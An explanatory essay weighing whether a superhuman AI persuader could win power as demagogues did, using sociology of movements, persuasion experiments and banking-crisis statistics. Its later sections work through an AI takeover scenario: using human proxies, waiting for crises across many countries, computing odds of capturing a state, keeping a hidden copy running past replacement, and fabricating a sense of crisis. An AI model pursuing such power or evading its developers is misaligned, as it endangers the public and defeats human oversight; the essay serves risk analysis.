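# Whether a superhuman AI persuader would need crises, grievances and organizations as demagogues did

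## What is being asked, and what crisis, grievance and organization mean

A demagogue is a political leader who gains a mass following by appealing to popular fears, resentments and hopes. Some writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence cite demagogues, above all Adolf Hitler, as evidence that a person with little besides a gift for speaking can win enormous power. They infer that a machine that persuades better than any human could win at least as much. Critics of the comparison point out that Hitler spoke to a country that had lost a war and, later, millions of jobs. They argue that an AI would have to find a country in a similar state to win comparable power through persuasion.

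Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) contains an early version of the argument. It introduces lay readers to superintelligence, meaning a mind much more intelligent than any human. Alexander considers the objection that a single program could do little harm, much as a lone human without tools could do little against a pack of lions. He answers that the program would have all of human civilization to manipulate. He treats persuasion as a skill that a far greater intellect might learn like any other. His example is Hitler, who he says took over a continent through gifted speaking and a grasp of "people's darkest prejudices". He asks why a superintelligence should do worse than a human so much less skilled. He later speaks of Hitler as a "lower-bound" on superintelligent persuaders, but only in passing, in an "if" clause that introduces a parallel point about the inventor of Bitcoin.

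If Hitler's talent lay partly in understanding his audience's prejudices, the audience had them before he arrived. According to the structural objection, demagogues succeed only where crisis, grievance and organization are already present, however skilled they are as speakers. On this view, an AI would depend on the same conditions, so greater skill would not by itself bring it greater power.

The structural view is that a persuader's success depends mainly on conditions it did not create. Kershaw (1998) writes in *Hitler, 1889-1936* that without a lost war, a revolution and a pervasive sense of humiliation, "Hitler would have remained a nobody" (quoted in Ovenden's 1998 review, *The Resistible Rise of Adolf Hitler*). History News Network's *The Making of the Führer* suggests that America, Britain or France, left in the condition of Germany in 1918–19, might have found a Führer of its own.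 Kershaw treats the conditions as necessary, while *The Making of the Führer* comes close to treating them as sufficient. The case against an AI demagogue requires only the weaker claim, that the conditions are necessary.

### The terms

A superhuman persuader here means an AI that changes minds or behaviour more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. An AI that wins over a desperate crowd has not outdone a human who failed with a contented one. It also need not be able to persuade anyone of anything. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Alexander has in mind a further step or two along the line that runs from a popular schoolchild through a good salesman to Steve Jobs, and he worries that readers will instead picture a godlike power of hypnosis and dismiss the whole idea. He expects such a step because charisma seems to follow a bell curve. How far out the most charismatic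 person stands depends on how many people there are, so it would be a strange coincidence if that person also stood at the limit of what is possible. This is a fair argument about skill, but it leaves open how much power the extra skill would bring, which is what the structural view disputes.

A crisis is a disruption, such as defeat in war, mass unemployment or state failure, that makes many people doubt the existing order at the same time. Hitler was already filling halls in Munich in 1920, yet before the Depression his party took only 2.6 percent of the national vote. In September 1930, with the economy collapsing, it took 18.3 percent, according to Ovenden's review. The slump's effect is hard to isolate because Hitler's message had also changed. In the 1930 campaign he seldom spoke explicitly of Jews and dwelt on parliamentary government's failure to hold the nation together.

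A grievance is a wrong that a person feels, blames on someone and wants put right. A crisis need not have a culprit. A flood that nobody could have prevented is a crisis but may cause no grievance, and people can hold a grievance for decades while the state functions well. The Versailles Treaty of June 1919 gave Germans a grievance by taking territory and assigning Germany guilt for the war. Kershaw describes a sense of "national disgrace" throughout the country that guaranteed extreme nationalists a hearing. In his speeches, Hitler blamed, among others, the politicians who had signed the armistice and the Jews, whom he claimed were behind every evil.

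People with grievances differ in how open they are to a given appeal. A predisposed person is someone whose beliefs, needs or state of mind already make them likely to accept it. Kershaw writes that Hitler's fervour conveyed its message to "those already predisposed to it", and adds that the people Hitler drew in these early years were still a small minority of the local population.

Organization means the members, money, discipline, local branches and allies that turn support into coordinated action. By 1932 the Nazi party had over 1.4 million members, and its paramilitary wing, the SA, had 400,000 men, according to Ovenden. The SA grew out of a squad that the party formed in 1920 to deal with trouble at its meetings. A sympathetic listener strengthens a party only by acting after the speech, for example by joining, paying dues and standing guard at the next meeting.

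### Four kinds of success

When people disagree about whether an AI could "do what Hitler did", they may have different achievements in mind. A persuader can change an opinion or get one person to act, for instance by giving money or voting. It can also build a mass movement, in which large numbers of people keep acting together, or take control of a state.

Winning agreement, getting people to act, building a movement and taking control of a state are different tasks, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the next. Acting requires a sacrifice that agreeing does not, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI persuasion's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A movement requires still more, since each member has to expect that the others will turn up. Control of a state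 depends on the people who already command the army, the police and the civil service, and they may be few and hard to sway with speeches to a crowd.

Hitler's career shows the gap at the top of this scale. As Ovenden recounts, two thirds of German voters had rejected him when the circle around President Hindenburg offered him the chancellorship in January 1933, in a cabinet where Nazis held a minority of the posts. His mass following made him worth bargaining with, but a handful of conservative politicians who expected to contain him put him in office. In his phrase about taking over a continent, Alexander attributes all of this, and the German army's later conquests, to oratory.

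### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers can measure changes of opinion and single acts fairly precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues asked online participants how much they agreed with a stance on British policy, and averaged three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each participant either to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

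The result is a percentage-point effect, the average shift on the 0–100 scale compared with the control group. Suppose agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who met a persuader and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The effect is then 11 points, because 3 of the 14 would have come without persuasion, perhaps from thinking about the question a second time. The study's statistical model also adjusts for each participant's starting attitude and for the issue. Elite competitive debaters achieved 8.3 points in this study. AI out-persuaded every group of expert humans it faced.

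An average of this sort does not show how the effect is distributed, which would matter to a demagogue. The average is 10 points if everyone moves by 10, but also if a fifth of the people move by 50 and the rest do not move. The first result might change the outcome of a close referendum, and the second might supply recruits.

To measure acts, the same team gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to a charity after the conversation, so one percentage point means an extra penny per person. Donating is real behaviour, but it involved very little money here and is far removed from joining a street army.

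No comparable experiment exists for movements or states, because nobody can randomly assign demagogues to some countries and not others. The evidence has to come from history, where crises, grievances, organizations and demagogues tend to appear together and no one can vary them one at a time.

### Three meanings of "need"

The claim that a demagogue needs a grievance or an organization can mean at least three things. The grievance or organization may be a bottleneck, which limits the result however good everything else is. It may be a multiplier, which scales the effect of persuasion up or down. Or it may have a substitute, so that more of something else can make up for its absence.

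The choice of rule can determine whether an AI or a human demagogue scores higher. Suppose that a human demagogue in bad times scores 1 each for persuasion, grievance and organization, and that an AI in calmer times scores 3 for persuasion, because it is a much better speaker, but only 0.2 for grievance and 1 for organization. The human's overall score is 1 under all three rules. The AI's is 0.2 under the bottleneck rule, which takes the lowest score; 0.6 under the multiplier rule, which multiplies the scores; and 1.4 under the substitute rule, which averages them.

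| Rule | Human demagogue | AI | Persuasion score at which the AI would draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck (lowest score) | 1 | 0.2 | None |
| Multiplier (product) | 1 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Substitute (average) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The numbers are illustrative. Grievance has no unit, and a score of 3 for persuasion just means "a lot better". But the same AI in the same country achieves either a fifth of what the demagogue did or comfortably more than he did, depending only on how the factors combine. Much of the dispute is over which rule holds. Someone who calls Hitler a lower bound is assuming either something like the substitute rule or that the AI would meet conditions as favourable as his. Someone who says that an AI would get nowhere in a stable and prosperous country is assuming a bottleneck.

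The best use of an AI's effort also depends on the rule. Raising its grievance score from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the bottleneck result to 0.4. It also doubles the multiplier result to 1.2, which puts the AI ahead of the human. The average rises only from 1.4 to about 1.47. So if the bottleneck or multiplier rule is right, an AI with persuasive skill to spare would do better to work on the missing condition than to become more eloquent.

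The historical evidence does not establish a single rule, and it may be a mistake to expect one for all four kinds of success. When Hitler joined the party in 1919, it was one of about seventy-three *völkisch* groups (extreme nationalist and racist circles) in Germany, according to Kershaw. They all drew on the same defeat and much the same resentments, and most stayed small. Kershaw accepts Hitler's boast that only he could draw crowds for his party. Grievance seems to have been plentiful and persuasion scarce in this case, which fits the bottleneck and the multiplier equally well.

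Kershaw notes one exception among these groups, the German Nationalist Protection and Defiance Federation, which relied heavily on print and distributed 7.6 million pamphlets in 1920 alone. It passed 200,000 members within its three years of existence, at a time when Hitler's party, with its star speaker, had reached 3,300. Leaflets and an organization seem to have substituted quite well for a great orator in gathering members. But the federation had no clear political aims and no tie to any party, which in Kershaw's judgment hampered its effectiveness, and many of its members later went over to the Nazis.

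### Existing, and existing beforehand

The claim that demagogues need a crisis is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean that a crisis must exist by the time the persuader wins power, or that others must have made the crisis beforehand. The examples usually offered for the structural view support the first reading more directly than the second. Hitler did not cause the defeat of 1918, but his use of a crisis made by others does not show that nobody could make one on purpose.

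Several replies to the structural view accept its first claim but reject its second. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grants that dictators rose in unstable times, but argues that an actor can destabilize a stable society or wait through years of failure for an opening, as Lenin did. It describes the AI working through a human proxy, a person who acts in public on the AI's behalf, knowingly or not, or, more realistically, through several proxies.

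A defender of the structural view can reply that bringing down a government or wrecking an economy is itself a large undertaking. If it takes organized people, the AI still needs an organization first, before it can create its crisis. The strength of this reply depends on whether a small organization can grow, and here the German case supports the structural view less than its defenders might expect. Hitler did not create the war or the treaty, and he started with an existing party, army contacts and a city full of nationalist clubs. But the party had 190 members in January 1920, and Kershaw attributes its growth to 3,300 by August 1921 largely to Hitler's public profile, so Hitler built a good part of the organization himself by speaking.

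## The view that every persuader depends on conditions it did not create

Sociologists and psychologists developed several versions of the structural view, most of them long before anyone applied it to AI. They disagree about which outside conditions a persuader depends on, and so about where an AI would fail.

### Leaders and the people who recognize them

The German sociologist Max Weber brought the word "charisma" into the study of politics. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) uses it for a quality that leads people to treat someone as exceptional, even superhuman, and to follow that person as a leader. In his account, the followers' recognition of this quality decides whether the leader's authority is valid, regardless of whether the leader really has unusual powers. Psychologically, he writes, this recognition is complete personal devotion, "arising out of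 enthusiasm, or of despair and hope".

Despair is more common in bad times. An article at History News Network quotes Weber's remark that in times of "psychic, physical, economic, ethical, religious, political distress" the natural leaders have not been officeholders. Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, collects similar passages, including one in which a drought or a military threat "activates" the charisma of a magician or hero who has little influence in normal times. Barisione infers that the crisis first creates a demand for rescue, and that the leader is whoever holds the position or offers the message that best meets it. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) reads Weber similarly, and traces charismatic authority more to the followers' recognition than to the leader's magnetism.

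Followers can also withdraw their recognition. Weber expects a leader to lose authority after a long run of failure, above all if the followers get no benefit. In China, he notes, a drought or a flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, although he had caused neither. Weber's examples of charisma include Kurt Eisner, who led the revolution in Munich in November 1918. Two months later, Eisner's party won only a handful of seats in the Bavarian election.

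Weber only partly supports the structural view, however. As Barisione acknowledges, Weber also wrote that charismatic powers develop only in people who already have the germ of them, and in his late lectures and newspaper articles he spoke of born leaders. Perhaps the fairest reading is that distress creates an opportunity that only some people have the gift to use. This fits the German case, where most of the nationalist groups that had the same opportunity as Hitler's stayed small.

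Weber also separates authority from influence. Someone skilled in discussion has influence, he writes, much as an attractive person or a good athlete does. Authority exists only where a group of people will probably obey a command, and exercising it over large numbers normally requires a staff who can be relied on to carry out the leader's policy. An AI that won every argument would have great influence in this sense, but it would not yet have people who would obey its commands.

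### From discontent to action

In 1962 the American sociologist Neil Smelser tried to specify everything that must come together before people act collectively. He had in mind panics, riots, reform movements and revolutions, in which people act on a shared belief in order to change some part of social life. He borrowed the economists' idea of value added. A factory turns ore into steel, shapes the steel and then paints it. Paint adds value to a car body but none to a heap of ore. Smelser argued that each cause of collective behaviour likewise contributes only within the limits that the others have set. A financial panic shows how his six causes fit together:

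1. **Structural conduciveness.** Social arrangements must permit the behaviour. Where property passes only to first-born sons when the father dies, nobody can sell in a hurry. On an open money market everybody can.
2. **Structural strain.** Something must threaten or deprive people. In a panic, investors face the loss of their assets.
3. **A generalized belief.** People come to share an account of where the strain comes from and what to do about it, for example that the banks are rotten and depositors should get out.
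4. **A precipitating factor.** A particular event, such as the closure of one bank, makes the belief seem confirmed.
5. **Mobilization.** People start to act. Smelser thought the behaviour of leaders extremely important here.
6. **Social control.** Governments, courts, police and the press may relieve the strain beforehand or contain the outbreak once it has begun. This bears on all the other causes.

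A demagogue who mobilizes a crowd therefore relies on a strain, a shared belief, a triggering event and a society that permits the movement. Smelser's theory makes each of these a bottleneck, so if people feel no strain, better speeches achieve little.

In the theory, the causes must take effect in a fixed order, but they can arise in a different one. A manufacturer can mix the paint long before anyone shapes the steel, and a conspiracy theory can circulate for decades before a slump gives people a reason to act on it. Smelser also allowed that a subversive organization might engineer an outburst by exploiting existing unrest. Under his theory, then, a persuader could spread the belief and build the organization in advance, as well as stir up a crowd at the last moment. It would still have to wait for the strain or find some way of causing it.

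The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr concentrated on the strain. His book *Why Men Rebel* (1970) explains protest and rebellion through relative deprivation, the gap people perceive between what they believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. If people feel entitled to a standard of living of 60, on an arbitrary scale, and think they can attain 55, the gap is 5. If conditions improve so that they think they can attain 65, but they now feel entitled to 85, the gap grows to 20 although everyone is better off. Walker and Smith, in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, give the example of urban riots that followed a period when minorities had made economic and political gains but their hopes had risen faster than their conditions.

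Because both sides of the gap are perceptions, nobody can infer a country's discontent from its income statistics. Gurr (2011), in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, points out that the protesters against globalization were mainly young people in rich countries who, objectively, benefited from it. For a gap to lead to rebellion in his model, people must also believe that political action is justified and useful. Rebellion also depends on how their capacity to act compares with the government's capacity to repress them or channel their anger.

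The structural view has the same weakness as relative deprivation, which Walker and Smith warn is seductive as an explanation after the event. Once a revolt has happened, a historian can nearly always find some hope that had been disappointed. Showing that deprivation caused the revolt would also require looking at places where hopes were equally disappointed and no one revolted.

Places of that kind are the starting point for resource mobilization theory, which American sociologists developed in the 1970s. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald suppose that any society contains enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters, provided that somebody organizes them effectively and has the backing of an established elite. If discontent is nearly constant, it cannot explain why a movement arises in one decade and not the next, so the explanation must lie in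 things that vary more, such as money, members' time and allies. McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it resources. A persuader who won a million adherents would still need constituents. McCarthy and Zald also suggest that organizers can manufacture grievances, which would make grievance the easiest of the conditions to supply.

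Few sociologists now accept the theory in this stark form. A reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison course *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization* calls some of the article's hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, adds resources, organization and political opportunity to discontent without replacing it. Arthur (2009), in *Resurrecting Smelser*, objects that most research on movements, including resource mobilization theory, starts only after a group believes that something must change. That omission matters here because a persuader would probably make the most difference while that shared belief is forming.

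### Why listeners are hard to move

All these theories assume that a crowd in the right state will listen. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people evolved to check what they hear. If they had been easy to fool, speakers would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and communication would have broken down. People compare a message with what they already believe, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier therefore argues, partly from studies of Nazi broadcasting, that propaganda succeeds mostly where it tells people what they already accept. On this account, a demagogue gains a following by finding out what a crowd already wants and advocating it.

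Mercier adds that people are much more willing to say they believe something than to act on it when that means making sacrifices. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding abused children. Nearly all of the many people who claimed to believe it did nothing, though some left the restaurant a bad review. One man went there with a rifle, which is roughly how one would expect someone to act if they really thought children were locked inside.

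People still change their minds when they meet a good argument or a source they have reason to trust, and this openness is as much a part of Mercier's theory of "open vigilance" as the vigilance is. The theory can accommodate the shifts of opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, particularly since the questions concerned public policy and the participants had nothing to lose by reconsidering. It fits less well with the idea that a persuader could talk large numbers of people into things that plainly harm them.

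In a post on the forum LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asks whether superhuman persuasion exists. He observes that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that there are no good examples of one succeeding repeatedly in different political environments. If political genius were a general skill, it should carry over from one environment to another, as skill at chess does. He thinks that being the right person at the right time explains the record better. He finds no strong examples of extraordinary persuasion in private life either. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level, their success comes from finding the right audience and making many attempts.

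His more general argument is about skill ceilings, meaning how far the best possible player could outperform a competent one. The ceiling is very low in noughts and crosses, where any attentive adult can force a draw, and very high in chess. Oldenziel suggests that high ceilings are rare and typically occur in formal systems with clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Persuasion has none of these features, and its targets adapt and resist. Political forecasting seems to him a closely related skill that can be measured, and even the best forecasters beat others only over fairly short horizons.

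The argument from political careers is weaker than it looks, because politicians who win power in one country rarely move to another and start again from nothing. The thread under the post also offers Lyndon Johnson as a possible example of real political talent, based on Robert Caro's biography. Caro shows Johnson coming to dominate student politics at a Texas teachers' college, then a club of congressional aides, and eventually the United States Senate. That is close to the repeated success Oldenziel says is missing. But each of these bodies already existed, with offices to capture and members who wanted favours, and Johnson was best known for working on people one at a time. His career suggests that talent can carry over from place to place while still depending on organization.

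Noise is not a decisive objection either, because a small advantage can show over many attempts. Poker is noisy and adversarial, yet in 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals over 10,000 hands. Suppose an ordinary persuader succeeds in half of all attempts and a better one in 52 percent. Over ten attempts, chance variation is much larger than the difference between them. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the better persuader can expect 5,200 successes to the other's 5,000, a lead about four times the typical chance variation. A human politician fights a handful of campaigns, but an AI could hold enough conversations for a small edge to show, and it could learn from the results. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, however. A coup or a general election is a single event, and talking to millions of people beforehand would not remove the luck from it.

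One commenter in the thread accepts Oldenziel's case for mass persuasion but rejects it for individuals. A speech to a nation has to suit everyone at once, so the speaker can probably learn most of what there is to know from a few facts about the public as a whole. A persuader has more to work with when targeting an individual, because most people have left a lot of data about themselves online and most have inconsistent preferences that a persuader could exploit. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter argues that general intelligence correlates with success in almost every field, even among the most able people. A counterargument is that the correlation is weaker than this and varies between fields, and that extra intelligence soon adds little where outcomes are hard to predict.

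Another commenter imagines a politician who spends fifteen minutes in private with each voter, volunteering opinions the voter already holds. The politician then publishes a vague manifesto, and each voter reads their own meaning into it. No human candidate has time to do this. The method is also little like the hypnotic power that sceptics have in mind, because no voter changes their position on any issue.

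### The argument applied to an AI

Put together, these theories support an argument against the AI demagogue that runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has built a mass movement or taken control of a state through persuasion without a crisis, a widespread grievance and an organization.
2. The people who did so found most of these conditions in place and could not have produced them by persuasion alone.
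3. What limited human persuaders also limits an AI, even one that can hold millions of separate conversations. **(This is the weakest premise.)**
4. In a stable country where the AI has no organization, at least one of the conditions is missing.
5. Therefore an AI could not build a movement or take control of a state there through persuasion, however skilled it was.

There is fair historical support for the claim that successful demagogues had crises, grievances and organizations, although McCarthy and Zald would consider the grievance condition trivial, since every country has grievances. The further claim that demagogues could not have created these conditions goes beyond the evidence, which mainly shows that they did not have to.

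The inference from human persuaders to an AI is weaker because no historical case bears on it directly. Some limits on human persuaders came from their audience and society, and these should also apply to an AI. No speech in Munich could have made Germany lose the war, and a listener who checks claims against prior beliefs will presumably do so whether a person or a machine makes them. Other limits came from the persuaders themselves. They could address only one audience at a time, for a limited number of hours a day, and had to say the same thing to everyone in the hall. An AI shares these limits only in part. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 117 years to hold a million conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

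The difference in scale can matter even if no listener becomes easier to persuade. Suppose a public consists of ten equal groups, each of which will accept a conclusion only if it follows from a belief peculiar to that group. A speech built on one of these beliefs wins a tenth of the public. A persuader that talks to everyone separately, and starts each time from the right belief, could in principle win them all. Listeners would still apply Mercier's checks in each conversation, and would accept the message because it fits what they already believe. The example is simplified, since people discuss what they have heard, and followers who were given ten different reasons may disagree about what to do next. But it shows that a vigilant audience limits a broadcaster more than it limits someone who can choose a different argument for each listener.

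Oldenziel's remark about salespeople supports the same conclusion. If success in sales comes mostly from finding the right audience and making many attempts, then a machine that can make millions of attempts has an advantage in both. At a success rate of 2 percent, a person who makes 50 calls a day gets one sale. A program with no more skill that makes a million calls gets 20,000. Its results would be superhuman even though it was no better than a person in any single conversation, so a low ceiling on skill would not by itself make an AI harmless.

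Holding large numbers of conversations would do much less to make up for a missing crisis than for a missing organization. Much of what a party's staff does is talk to people, keep track of them and ask them for things. But if people have jobs, trust the courts and expect next year to resemble this one, talking to each of them does not change those facts. The argument for AI's limits is therefore strongest for crisis and weakest for organization.

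### Which condition is scarce

These theories concern different shortages and lead to different expectations about an AI, although people often cite them together as if they made a single case.

| Source | What is scarce | What follows for an AI persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | Distress, and followers' recognition | It gains little authority in ordinary times. In a crisis it could gain a great deal, and lose it again if it failed to help its followers. |
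| Smelser | Whichever stage is missing | It can prepare beliefs and members in advance, but nothing happens until the remaining conditions are met. |
| Gurr | A felt gap between entitlement and prospects, with the capacity to act on it | It does best where hopes have outrun conditions, and badly where a government responds with reform. |
| McCarthy and Zald | Money, members' time and allies | It could succeed in a calm country if it can raise funds and supply labour. |
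| Mercier | Messages that fit what people already believe | It mostly strengthens and directs existing opinion, except where it has good arguments or has earned trust. |
| Oldenziel | Room for skill | It does little better than a talented human in a single conversation. |

The sharpest conflict is between Gurr, who originally emphasized discontent, and McCarthy and Zald, who emphasized the resources needed to organize. If serious discontent is rare, a prosperous and well-governed country has good protection against an AI demagogue. But if discontent is common everywhere, prosperity protects such countries very little, and they have stayed quiet because organizing people is slow and expensive. An AI that made organizing cheap would then remove the main obstacle. Someone who uses resource mobilization theory to show that Hitler needed a party should therefore be more worried about AI than someone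 who relies on relative deprivation, because organizing is the kind of work that software may be able to do.

Gurr has since moved towards his critics. He accepts the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that whether and how people are organized is the immediate source of political action, but he adds that their grievances and beliefs shape how they organize, which he thinks Tilly neglected. If he is right, the two conditions are harder to supply separately than the table suggests. An AI with ample funds could rent offices and send messages in a contented country, but it would struggle to find volunteers. One that stirred up anger without giving people a way to act together would produce complaints but little collective action. Gurr also concedes that researchers do not understand well how skilful communicators create a common identity across national borders and use it to mobilize people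 in many places at once.

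## The view that an AI could wait for a crisis or bring one about

Like McCarthy and Zald, Scott Alexander thinks discontent is common everywhere, but he sees skill rather than resources as the scarce factor. A comment under the newsletter *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes his exchange with the blogger nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI doing as well as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" who won over people with no inclination to join a cult. Alexander replied that history already contains people a level above Hubbard. He named Hitler, and above him Mohammed, who began by converting his own family and ended as the ruler of Arabia. Alexander granted that Hitler took advantage of existing racism and discontent, but wrote that "there's only been one Hitler" even though these conditions have existed everywhere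 and always.

### Why there was only one Hitler

The inference is weaker than it sounds, because luck could produce the same record. Suppose 1,000 equally gifted agitators each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over a country. The chance that none succeeds is about 37 percent, and so is the chance that exactly one does. If one did, his rise would look remarkable to a biographer, even though he was no more gifted than the other 999.

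A rare combination of conditions could also explain why discontent is common but a Hitler is rare, even if there is no shortage of talented speakers. If defeat in war, economic collapse and a paralysed parliament each affect one country in ten, and do so independently, only one country in a thousand has all three.

Two comparisons help a little in separating these explanations. Hitler's party eventually outgrew all the rival nationalist groups that had the same defeat to exploit, which suggests that he had something their leaders lacked. The second comparison is between periods of his own career. He could draw crowds throughout the 1920s, yet his party won few votes until the Depression. Both comparisons have flaws. One of the groups was likely to outgrow the others whatever the quality of its leader, and the Nazis' message and organization also changed over the period. Still, the comparisons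 fit the view that skill and crisis multiply each other's effects better than the view that either one alone explains his rise.

Alexander also mentions people who hated Hitler, went to a speech or two out of curiosity, and ended up pledging their lives to his cause. Such stories over-represent converts, because people who went home unimpressed had little reason to write about it. Mohammed's career also doesn't let us separate the effect of his skill from that of his circumstances. Feuding clans in Medina wanted him as an arbitrator, and after his death his followers attacked the Byzantine and Persian empires, which had recently fought each other for a quarter of a century.

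None of this shows that human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible, an idea Mowshowitz calls absurd. He suggests starting with an imitation of the best human persuaders and giving it better observation of the listener, unlimited time to think, and the chance to rehearse each conversation with simulated people. He concedes that nobody knows how early this ability would appear relative to other AI capabilities. But if a crisis multiplies the effect of persuasion, even this persuader would do much better during one.

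### Waiting for an opening

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could wait for a crisis. The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thought of power as an efficient market, in which people notice new tactics and push back, so nobody can take over a society as suddenly as a hacker takes over a computer. The essay responds that revolutions are still common and that people who want power can prepare for them. Besides waiting, as Lenin did, an AI could support several human proxies and put more effort into whichever made progress.

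This argument is strongest if most of the demagogues who succeeded did so by luck, because someone with enough resources can make up for bad luck by trying more often. If each agitator has one chance in a thousand, as in the example above, a sponsor who backed all 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The argument therefore does not depend on Alexander's claim that skill is the scarce factor.

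The essay leaves room for ambition as well as luck. It points out that dictators have often had an unusually explicit desire for power, and that Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. This kind of ambition is rare in the population but much less rare among dictators, so it probably helps. But if one person in a hundred had it, and it multiplied their chances of becoming a dictator by 100, about half of all dictators would have this ambition. Nearly everyone who had it would still fail, because their initial chance was so small.

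### How often crises come

Economists have counted banking crises more carefully than most other kinds, so their frequency gives a rough idea of how long the wait might be. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) lists 151 of them between 1970 and 2017. A country normally qualifies if its banks are in serious distress and its government responds with at least three of six drastic measures, such as nationalizing important banks or freezing deposits. The list covers 165 countries over 48 years, so the rate is about 1.9 percent per country per year.

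Suppose an AI has proxies in 30 countries and waits five years, a total of 150 country-years. It can expect 150 × 0.019 = 2.85 crises. The chance that one country gets through one year without a crisis is 0.981, so the chance that all 30 get through all five years is 0.981^150, or about 0.056. The AI therefore has a 94 percent chance of at least one crisis.

Using the crisis to gain power is the harder part. If a persuader could turn 2 percent of crises into control of a state, its chance of success would be 0.019 × 0.02 = 0.00038 in any one country-year, and only about 6 percent over 150 country-years.

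The result changes a great deal with the number of countries, the length of the wait and the share of crises that the persuader can exploit:

| Where and for how long | Expected crises | Chance of power if 2% of crises are usable | If 10% are usable | If 20% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, 40 years | 0.76 | 1.5% | 7% | 14% |
| 30 countries, 5 years | 2.85 | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 165 countries, 10 years | 31 | 47% | 96% | Over 99% |

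The top row roughly describes a human politician, who has one country and one career. If 2 percent of crises were usable, an AI that worked in every country for a decade would have about thirty times the politician's chance, even if it were no better at exploiting a crisis. This is the strongest argument for waiting and using many proxies, but it depends heavily on the usable share, which nobody has measured. Two percent would mean about three of the 151 crises. One candidate is Venezuela, which had a banking crisis in 1994 and in 1998 elected as president Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992. The banks were only one of many things that had gone wrong there.

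The two sides also disagree about what share of crises a superhuman persuader could use. Those who think skill is scarce expect such an AI to exploit far more crises than human politicians do. Defenders of the structural view expect the share to stay low, because most crises occur in countries where the other conditions are missing.

Banking crises are an imperfect measure of the crises that matter to a demagogue. Many are too mild. Laeven and Valencia estimate the output each country lost by comparing its production over the first four years with its earlier trend. For the crises that began in 2008, they put the cumulative loss at 65 percent of a year's trend output in Greece and 12 percent in Germany. For India in 1993 they find no loss. Switzerland and Luxembourg are on the list for 2008, and neither came close to revolution. The list also leaves out lost wars, failed states, and the 236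 currency crises and 74 government debt crises that Laeven and Valencia count separately. Adding the currency and debt crises would overstate the number of opportunities for a demagogue, because they often coincide with banking crises or follow them.

The calculation also treats each country-year as an independent draw, although crises come in waves. In the database, 24 of the 151 banking crises began in 2007 or 2008, and none began in the three years before. Clustering leaves the average number of crises the same but raises the chance that none occurs during a wait of fixed length. Suppose that half of all five-year periods are bad, with a crisis rate of 3.5 percent per country-year, and half are quiet, with a rate of 0.3 percent, so that the average is still 1.9 percent. An AI watching 30 countries is almost certain to see a crisis in a bad period but has only a 36 percent chance in a quiet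 one. Its overall chance falls from 94 percent to about 68 percent.

This would matter less to an AI that could wait longer than five years, and it might even help. A human leader could not have campaigned in 24 countries at once in 2008, but an AI with proxies in all of them could have. But its attempts would not be independent either, because if investigators in one country exposed the operation, other countries would start looking for it.

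Waiting involves difficulties that are not included in the arithmetic. Lenin pursued the same aim for decades, but developers tend to replace their AI models after a year or two. A system planning to wait ten years would need successors that shared its aim, or a copy of itself that kept running without anyone noticing. It would also have to keep its proxies loyal and active through years in which they achieved nothing. The Nazi party had spent most of the 1920s recruiting members and opening branches before it benefited from the Depression, so an AI that looked for proxies only after a crisis began would probably be too late.

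### Persuading people that they are in a crisis

An impatient AI could try to create the crisis itself. The easiest way would be to convince people that they are already in one, which the political scientist Benjamin Moffitt thinks populists do routinely. In *How to Perform Crisis* (2015), he argues that populists help produce the sense of crisis they depend on, whereas the usual view is that a crisis comes first and populism follows. They pick out a failure, link it to others so that it looks like part of something larger, and insist that time is running out. They blame an elite or a minority and use the media to spread the message. They offer simple remedies and strong leadership, and then have to keep the sense of crisis going because their appeal would fade without it.

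Colin Hay's *Narrating Crisis* (1996) shows how this can happen on a national scale. In the winter of 1978–79, British lorry drivers, refuse collectors, hospital workers and, in Liverpool, gravediggers went on strike over pay. Hay argues that newspapers and Conservative politicians presented these separate disputes as symptoms of a single problem, an overextended state held to ransom by the trade unions. The *Sun* summed up the prime minister's attitude in the headline "Crisis? What Crisis?", words he had never used. The strikes became known as the Winter of Discontent, and the Conservatives won the election that May. In Hay's account, several stories compete to explain the same failures, and the one that wins need not be the most accurate, but it must make simple sense of people's experience and point to a decisive remedy.

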